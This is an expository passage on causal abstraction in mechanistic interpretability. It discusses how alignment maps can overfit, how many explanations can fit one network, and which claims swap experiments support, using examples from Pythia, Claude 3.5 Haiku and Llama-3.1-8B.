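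The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from examples. To test whether it can be learned, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network, which can represent complicated functions and still run backwards.

On the paired-relations task, rotations gave much lower accuracy in the third layer than in the first. With the non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. The drop with rotations therefore shows only that a rotation can't isolate the information about P in the third layer, not that the layer has lost it. With the most complex map, even a network with random weights scored above 80%.

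The next experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. As in the GPT-2 experiments, the model's task was to complete a phrase such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named.

Of the four models, only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the non-linear map reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the work with five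 other training runs, they got mostly similar results, though they found no good alignment in one run.

On the paired-relations task, multi-layered reversible networks learned the maps well for two of the three algorithms tested. For the third, which stores the first item, accuracy stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity, because when they cut the training set to 1,000 examples, the map fitted those examples with over 99% accuracy. Geiger and colleagues write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps whose existence the theorem guarantees, but on this task that is true only of the third algorithm.

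### Success on a task the network cannot do

Untrained models can get perfect scores even though the fifth condition requires the network to solve the task, because that condition matters only when no swap takes place. If we translate a hidden state with an invertible map and then translate it back, the state is unchanged and the network gives its own answer, right or wrong. The same happens when we use one input as both base and source. When the two inputs differ, the map can turn the combined state into a hidden state that produces the correct answer, even if the network could never have found that answer itself.

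The difference hardly affects the accuracy score. Suppose the network gets half of 1,000 inputs wrong. Of the million possible swaps, only 1,000 pair an input with itself, and 500 of those must fail. If the network meets the other four conditions, the lookup construction gets every other swap right and scores 99.95%.

The algorithm is still not an abstraction of the untrained model, because the consistency equation must also hold for runs without interventions. Researchers can catch this failure by reporting the network's ordinary accuracy next to its score on swaps. That check won't reveal whether a network solves the task by some other algorithm, which is the more worrying case for anyone trying to explain a working model.

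### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability guarantee a unique explanation of a fixed behaviour. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found no unique explanation at any stage. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms aligned with the same network, and one algorithm could align with different parts of it.

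We can do a similar count by hand for the thirteen-variable network with items of 0 and 1. Its eight hidden units give 256 ways to keep some and set the rest to zero. Exactly four of these give the right answer for every input. All four keep the first layer and the units g₁ and g₂, and they differ only in whether they keep g₃, g₄, both or neither.

The smallest of the four circuits has thousands of interpretations. Suppose we describe each unit as a logical function of the units before it, counting a unit as "on" if its activation is positive. The four units that feed g₁ have 16 on-off combinations, but only nine occur in ordinary runs. The function can give either output for each of the other seven, so 2⁷, or 128, functions fit g₁ equally well. The same is true of g₂. The last unit could be "g₁ or g₂" or "g₁ or g₂ but not both", since the two are never on together. That makes 128 × 128 ×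 2, or 32,768, interpretations.

Most of these differ only over states the network never reaches, and setting the units by hand would show which function each one computes. The choice of circuit matters more, because two circuits that give identical answers can support different algorithms. Consider an algorithm with one variable for "only the first pair differs" and another for "only the second pair differs", which answers "no" if either is true. It fits g₁ and g₂ in the smallest circuit but fails in the full network. If both pairs differ in the base and only the first differs in the source, swapping g₁ brings the total to 1 − 1.98, or −0.98, and the network answers "yes" where the algorithm predicts "no".

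Several explanations of a network can all be correct if they describe different stages. In the smallest circuit, P and Q describe the first layer and the two "only" variables describe the second, so both algorithms are correct. The problem arises when two algorithms give conflicting accounts of the same stage. Méloux and colleagues point to inner interpretability, a framework in which researchers validate an explanation by several complementary criteria. This would help if the criteria rule out different explanations, but it would do little if they all rely on the same kind of swap.

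### Linear maps

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues tested it on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task involves three pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. One algorithm, And-Or, records whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches. The other, And-Or-And, records whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match.

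Researchers trained one network to hold the And-Or variables in its second layer and another to hold the And-Or-And variables in the same layer. They then tested both algorithms on the second layer of each network.

| Network trained on | Algorithm tested | Accuracy with rotations | Accuracy with non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | about 100% | near 100% |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | about 75% | near 100% |
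| And-Or | And-Or | about 100% | near 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | about 65% | near 100% |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, while non-linear maps did not distinguish the two. This is good evidence for the restriction, but the test was easy because training had put each variable in its own group of units, where even a search without rotation could find it. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a network stored a variable in a non-linear form.

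Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store the symbols in a way no linear map can separate. They know of no such case in a large pretrained language model. They also mention an argument from neuroscience that information is easy for later stages to use when it is easy to extract linearly. Linearity is therefore a reasonable starting assumption, but researchers can't then cite the success of linear maps as proof that networks encode everything linearly.

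A ban on non-linear maps would still allow linear maps that are more flexible than rotations. The maps in the table preserve lengths and angles, but the linear maps that linked the carry in Llama's addition to arbitrary changes in the answer can stretch one direction relative to another.

Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that rotations are more trustworthy, since their scores rise with the model's own performance, but they admit they cannot justify this formally. They compare the problem to an older one about probes. A more powerful probe finds more, but it becomes harder to tell whether the network or the probe computed the result. Researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

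### Natural parts, content and linguistics

Another proposal is to allow only maps whose variables correspond to natural parts of the system, which would exclude the lookup table. But trained networks spread variables over many units, so "natural" can't simply mean "a group of units", and the proposal needs another standard. Geiger and colleagues point out that a pure interventionist has no such standard. If causal explanation is about manipulation and control, there is no reason to reject an unnatural map that gives perfect control.

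Some philosophers would instead start from what the system's internal states represent and accept only the algorithms that respect this content. But many theories derive a state's content from its causal role. We need an alignment map to say what that role is, so we can't use the role to choose the map. The restriction helps only if something other than causal role determines content.

*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper, argues that the search for alignment maps is essentially unconstrained, and that linguistic theory can supply explicit constraints that experiments could refute. Its case studies come from phonology (the study of sound systems) and morphology (the study of word structure).

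For example, phonologists hold that "b" differs from "p" in the same way as "d" differs from "t", by voicing. If a model has a variable for voicing, a map learned from "b" and "p" should also work for "d" and "t". We would have no reason to expect this of a lookup table built from the first pair. The theory therefore provides a good test, though largely because the map has to work on new cases. We also can't tell in advance from the theory whether a model uses the linguists' categories. A model might produce the right forms in another way, which a researcher who allowed only variables from linguistic theory would miss.

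### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem much as they treat the circuit with the idle D₁. They are inclined to accept that the network implements the algorithm, however strange the map, because the map still gives a researcher control. They even see the theorem as partly good news, because its proof shows, in principle, how to gain this control.

They expect more of an explanation. They think this kind of control would be nearly all we could ask for if we wanted to understand only one fixed set of inputs and outputs, for one system at one time. In practice, the task is usually open-ended, and we see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict what it will do elsewhere, and perhaps after further training. An algorithm helps with these predictions only if the system applies the same procedure to new inputs. The child who has compared shapes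 and faces must give arrows the right values of "same" and "different" without help from the researcher's map.

This is more likely if the variables are ones the system itself uses. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks, and they expect that finding them will require understanding how the system learns. They add that learners and researchers both tend to favour short, general procedures, which gives some hope that the algorithms we propose are ones a network would learn.

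The Pythia experiments give this view some support. The main tests used new sentences, but the names in them could have appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find an alignment for the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100%, and a rotation did reasonably well.

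But the paired-relations results show that success on new inputs isn't enough to establish that a network implements an algorithm. The items in that task are lists of random numbers, so practically every test item is new, and the untrained network still scored above 80%. A flexible map can itself learn to compare any two items, in which case the success on new inputs comes from the map rather than the network. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network gives some idea of how much the map contributes.

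A correct prediction about ordinary runs is harder to get from the map alone, because an invertible map has no effect when nothing is swapped. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how well a model would do on variants of a task. One task asks whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might change the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. If a proposed variable predicts which of these variants the model will get wrong, the map can't have produced that result.

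### An abstraction that holds only for the tested inputs

A simple, linear map can still misidentify the cause. Imagine a circuit that copies its first input to an intermediate unit and from there to the output, and copies its second input to a unit that has no outgoing connections. Suppose we test it only on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

A high-level model might have a single input, which it copies to an intermediate variable and then to the output. We align the model's input with the circuit's second input, and the other two variables with the intermediate unit and the output. Every permitted test succeeds. On (0, 0), for instance, setting the intermediate variable to 1 makes the output 1 in both the model and the circuit. Yet the model implies that the second input caused the output, when it has no effect in the circuit. The input (1, 0) exposes the mistake, since the model predicts 0 and the circuit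 gives 1.

We could restrict the model to cases where the inputs are equal. Its predictions would then all be true, but it would still be wrong about which input is the cause, even for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Changing only the second input would reveal this, but the restricted test excludes that change.

Adding more inputs removes this error but not the general problem. For any circuit that passes on a finite list of inputs, we can describe another that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on the next one. Generalisation therefore always depends on an assumption about what kind of mechanism the system is likely to contain.

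### Rival causes of the same answer

In the network trained on And-Or-And, the evidence for a causal claim depends on the kind of map we use. Suppose the network answers "yes", and we ask whether the variable "the middle pair matches" caused that answer. With a non-linear map, almost every swap gives the result we would expect if it did, but with rotations about a quarter of the swaps don't.

And-Or and And-Or-And can't both be complete accounts of the layer. If only the first pair matches in one input and no pair matches in another, both And-Or-And variables are false for each input. Under And-Or, making the middle pair match should change the answer to "yes" for the first input but not for the second. A layer that held only the And-Or-And variables would be in the same state for both inputs, so the network must have kept further information about the pairs, which the non-linear map used.

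If a causal claim means only that a researcher with a suitable map can change the answer by setting the variable, both sets of variables are causes. The two claims are then compatible, because they describe different operations on the network. Woodward's revised definition of a cause also suggests this, since it requires only that some possible intervention work. But this standard is so easy to meet that meeting it tells us little about the network.

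If the claim is about how the network reached its answer in an ordinary run, the rival algorithms do compete, and the swaps alone aren't enough to choose between them. The activations written into the network during a swap are a better reason to prefer And-Or-And. When the variables have their own groups of units, a swap copies activations that the network itself produced for the source input. A non-linear map can write activations that appear in neither run, chosen because they lead to the predicted answer. The changed answer is weaker evidence of what the network does without the map when more of the new state comes from the map itself.

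## From a causal variable to a named concept

Swaps can show that some variable inside a network affects its answer, but calling that variable "sameness" or "Texas" needs separate evidence. For example, when the items in the hand-built network are 0 or 1, the first pair differs exactly when w + x is odd. We could therefore say that h₁ and h₂ record whether the items differ, or say that they record whether the sum is odd, and every swap that fits either description fits the other.

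An input containing a 2 can show whether h₁ and h₂ record a difference between items or an odd sum. In (0, 2, 1, 1), the items in the first pair differ but their sum is even. The activation h₂ is 2, the total before the last ReLU is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network outputs "no". This is the right output if h₁ and h₂ record a difference, whereas a network that recorded odd sums would output "yes". The two activations cause the output whichever name we give them.

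### Three criteria for representation

Geiger and colleagues summarise three criteria that Jacqueline Harding set out in 2023. An internal state represents a property, in the context of a task, if:

- Information: the state carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the state could misrepresent the property.

The third criterion distinguishes representing something from merely varying with it. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees in a 15-degree room, we say the thermometer is wrong.

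A swap experiment tests the first two criteria together. If the answer follows the source's value of the property across many varied sources, the swapped activations must vary with the property, and later layers must respond to that variation. Parasite features are an exception because the swap itself creates the link between the information and the output. A successful swap is therefore evidence of use only if the network makes the same link in ordinary runs.

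A swap can also force a misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues imagine two smiling faces and an intervention that sets the variable for "same expression" to "different", which makes the output wrong. Setting h₁ to 1 when both pairs match has the same effect in the hand-built network. This is a weak test, since an experimenter can force a wrong value into almost any variable that affects the answer. It is harder to show that a network has misrepresented the property without an intervention.

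### A variable that copies the error

Suppose a network does the paired-relations task with 20 printed symbols and makes one kind of mistake. When the first pair is the letter O followed by a zero, the network enters the internal state that matching pairs produce. If the second pair matches, the network wrongly answers "yes". The natural explanation is that it mistook the O and the zero for the same symbol.

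A variable for "same" correctly describes the network's state for 399 of the 400 possible first pairs, and a variable for "same, or the letter O followed by a zero" does so for all 400. If the source inputs contain every first pair equally often, the interchange-intervention accuracy is 99.75% for the first variable and 100% for the second.

On the second description, the network correctly recorded that the first pair met a strange condition, and then followed a rule that gives wrong answers. We can redescribe any error this way. If researchers always chose the variable with the best fit, no internal state would misrepresent anything, and Harding's third criterion would never be met.

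Geiger and colleagues accept that, on their definition, such a network strictly implements the algorithm that copies the error, and that the ordinary algorithm is only an approximate abstraction of the network. They suggest that misrepresentation may be possible only if we can sometimes prefer the less accurate description, and they mention several reasons to prefer it.

One is simplicity. The error-copying variable needs an extra clause for every mistake, and generally choosing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. But simplicity depends partly on our vocabulary, and "same" has a short description because we already have a word for it.

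Another is error correction. If a larger system tends to correct the wrong answer, "same" describes what the corrections move the network towards. This makes sense during training, when each wrong "yes" changes the weights. It helps less once training has ended, and if the training set labelled this pair wrongly, the corrections would move the network towards the exception.

Predicting new cases is the most useful reason for interpretability because researchers can test the predictions. Suppose we change the typeface and the network distinguishes the letter from the zero. The extra clause then predicts an error that does not occur, so "same" is the better name. If the network also confuses a lower-case L with a 1, both names predict wrongly, and "looks the same" is better than either.

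*Programmable Semantic Interventions* tests a similar choice in a real language model. Gemma-2-2B answered four-option multiple-choice science questions and got 79.7% of the training questions right. A site in the model might hold the position of the correct option or of the option the model favours. The researchers trained one subspace on the correct answers and another on the model's own probabilities, then swapped each subspace's values between new questions.

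In 111 of the 589 test pairs, the model had answered the source question wrongly. The subspace trained on the model's probabilities transferred the wrong answer in 85.9% of these pairs, and the one trained on correct answers did in 72.1%. The second subspace scored slightly higher, at 71.45% against 70.03%, on a benchmark that scores swaps against the correct answers and leaves out questions the model gets wrong. Those are the questions that would distinguish the two names, so the benchmark score is poor evidence for either. "The model's estimate of the correct position" would be a reasonable name for the variable, since an estimate can be wrong.

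### The "Texas" features

In larger models, researchers often name features by reading the text that activates them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and whether it first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the answer.

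The features come from a replacement model, which approximates Haiku's MLPs using 30 million features, each active on few inputs. The replacement model keeps Haiku's attention patterns and adds error terms for what it fails to reproduce. An **attribution graph**, built from this model, is a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their effects on each other and on the output.

The researchers labelled the features after looking at passages that activate them. They then manually grouped features that had related meanings and similar roles in the graph. The groups included "Texas", "Dallas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effect of any intervention, so they could not adjust either to fit the results. But they had already seen in the graph how the features were connected.

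They ran the interventions on Haiku itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and led the model to name other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. For the swap, they found a group of "California" features on the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

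This is good evidence for the low-level causal claim on this prompt, because changing the activations in the original model changed its answer as predicted. It supports the high-level claim less strongly. The researchers treated each group of features as a single variable, but the swap doesn't show that different combinations of "Texas" features would have the same effect. They also chose how strongly to inhibit and activate the features, so the altered state may be one that no prompt produces. Swaps that brought in places other than US states needed stronger activation to change the answer.

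The swap doesn't test whether the features constitute the variable. The researchers chose which features to group as "Texas", and including a feature with no effect wouldn't change the result. The replacement model also has features at every layer, so one "Texas" feature might be a cause of another. Blocking the features separately would help show which ones the variable depends on.

The passages that activate the features are evidence that they carry information about Texas, and the swap is evidence that the model uses it. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas", which counts against naming the "Texas" group "about to say Austin". But "the place whose capital is Austin" would fit these results as well as "Texas" does. Swapping the same features on a question about the state's governor or largest city would help to distinguish between the two names.

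Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are successes. The Texas result therefore shows that such a mechanism exists, but not how often Haiku uses one.

### When the expected name is wrong

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied a variable that passes the usual swap test under its obvious name, even though that name does not describe what the model computes. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?". Llama represents the months as points on a circle, so it might find the answer by moving six places around the circle. Or it might add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, get 14, and convert 14 to February.

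The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a variable named "output month". At layer 18 they found a subspace where swapping values between two months questions made the model give the source question's month 85.2% of the time. The figure was 98.3% for days of the week and 94.3% for hours of the day. But a subspace that held the sum would pass the same test, because later layers would turn the source's sum into the source's month.

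To distinguish between the hypotheses, they copied activations between questions about months and plain addition prompts such as "6+8=". They copied only the part of the activations in the combined output subspaces for the two tasks.

| Test at layer 18 | If the site holds the month | If the site holds the sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap between months questions | The source's month | The source's month | The source's month in 85.2% of swaps |
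| Copy from months to addition | The same result for sums of 3 and 15, which both mean March | The sum, so 3 and 15 give different results | The sum in over 60% of cases, and never a month |
| Copy from addition to months | No reason to expect a particular month | The month that matches the sum | The matching month about as often as Llama is right unaided |

The figure of over 60% includes cases where Llama gave the sum plus 100, such as 114 instead of 14. The study has no single score that compares the two hypotheses directly. However, copying from months to addition shows that the site carries information about the sum, and copying from addition to months shows that later layers can use a sum to choose a month.

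Llama's mistakes are also evidence that the variable represents the sum. When Llama answered a months question wrongly, copying the variable into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 and the right answer is June. Llama often computes the right sum on the questions it gets wrong, then fails to convert it to a month. This explanation places the error in a later step, so there is no need to posit a strange variable that reproduces it.

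Other results are consistent with this. The circle for the output month appears at the end of the prompt only in layers 22 to 25, after the inputs have been combined. Llama correctly answered every months question with a sum of 12 or less, but only 55% of those with a larger sum. If it were moving around a circle, passing December should make no difference. Feucht and colleagues also found 28 neurons in layer 18 that matter to all the tasks. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 95% to 24% on addition, and from 81% to 37% on questions about months up to a year ahead.

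The evidence is less clear for days of the week. To make the results fit, the researchers had to count Monday as 5 in the copying experiments and Saturday as 0 in another. They say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. When researchers choose the numbering after seeing the results, part of the fit comes from their choice.

### Which claims an intervention supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should match their wording to their evidence. Their position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, uses Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, whose three levels are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

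| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict whether the model refuses | Researchers can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
| For one harmful request that the model answered, a certain change would have led to refusal | The change would have caused refusal on this run | The same change would work on other requests |

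Evidence at the right level can still fit several explanations. Swapping a component may be enough to change a behaviour even if other components could produce it too, so the swap doesn't show that the component is necessary or unique. Likewise, if adding a direction to the hidden state makes a model more polite, Joshi and colleagues say that this identifies a way to control politeness, but not an internal variable for it. To call the direction an internal variable, they want evidence that it works on other kinds of input, that it affects little else, and that interventions on it combine properly with the model's other computations.

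A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This result depends on how the study classified verbs. For instance, it treated "encodes" as a word that can carry a counterfactual meaning, while accepting that authors may use it only by convention, so the study is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false findings.

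Some researchers think this level of care is unnecessary. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should choose practical test tasks and judge methods by their success on them. On this view, a direction that reliably produces refusals is useful whatever we call it. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. This reply is convincing against anyone who relies on the direction in untested conditions, but less so against someone who makes no claim about concepts and keeps testing. Joshi and colleagues accept that practical success may be enough for exploration.

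Their account of the third level is open to a different objection. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient both with and without a drug. For low-level variables, we can therefore often calculate the counterfactual once we specify what stays fixed. For high-level variables, we first need an alignment map, because a statement such as "If the model had not taken Dallas to be in Texas" does not specify a set of activations.

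The ladder also doesn't determine which name is right for a variable. "The items differ" and "their sum is odd" give the same answers at all three levels as long as the items are 0 and 1. Joshi and colleagues handle this with **equivalence classes**, sets of hypotheses that the available tests cannot distinguish. They compare the problem to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. In the months study, the addition prompts revealed this kind of hidden difference between hypotheses.

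### Three sentences about Austin

We can apply these distinctions to three ways of reporting the Texas result.

| Strength | Sentence | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | "Replacing these features changed Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento." | The swap in the original model, and a comparison with unrelated features at the same strength |
| Medium | "Haiku finds state capitals by way of an internal variable for the state." | Successful swaps across many cities and states, the same effect from different realisers, and signs that the variable has this role in ordinary runs |
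| Strong | "Haiku answered 'Austin' because it recognised that Dallas is in Texas." | All of the above, evidence that this answer depended on the variable, and tests that rule out other names for it |

The swap establishes the weak sentence without the comparison. That sentence describes one experiment and would stay true even if the features were mislabelled.

The medium sentence is about a range of prompts, so one swap is not enough to support it. Replacing the features from a Dallas prompt with those from a Houston prompt should leave the answer as Austin, while features from an Oakland or Seattle prompt should change it. Researchers should also check that the altered states resemble ones that Haiku reaches without intervention. The inhibition experiments provide some of the evidence about ordinary processing, because they show that "Dallas" features affect "Texas" features, as the sentence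 implies.

The strong sentence is about why Haiku gave a particular answer, so it matters that Lindsey and colleagues found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route through Texas. If the direct route alone would have produced "Austin", the "Texas" features may have contributed to the answer without being necessary for it. Inhibiting those features while holding the direct route at its normal strength would test this.

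"Recognised" also implies that Haiku could have been wrong about where Dallas is. A researcher could look for a city that Haiku places in the wrong state. If "Texas" features are active for a city in Oklahoma, Haiku should answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the city's state, and replacing them with "Oklahoma" features should correct the answer to "Oklahoma City". Haiku should also name the governor of Texas when asked for the governor of the city's state. We would have no reason to expect that second mistake if the variable represented only "the place whose capital is Austin".
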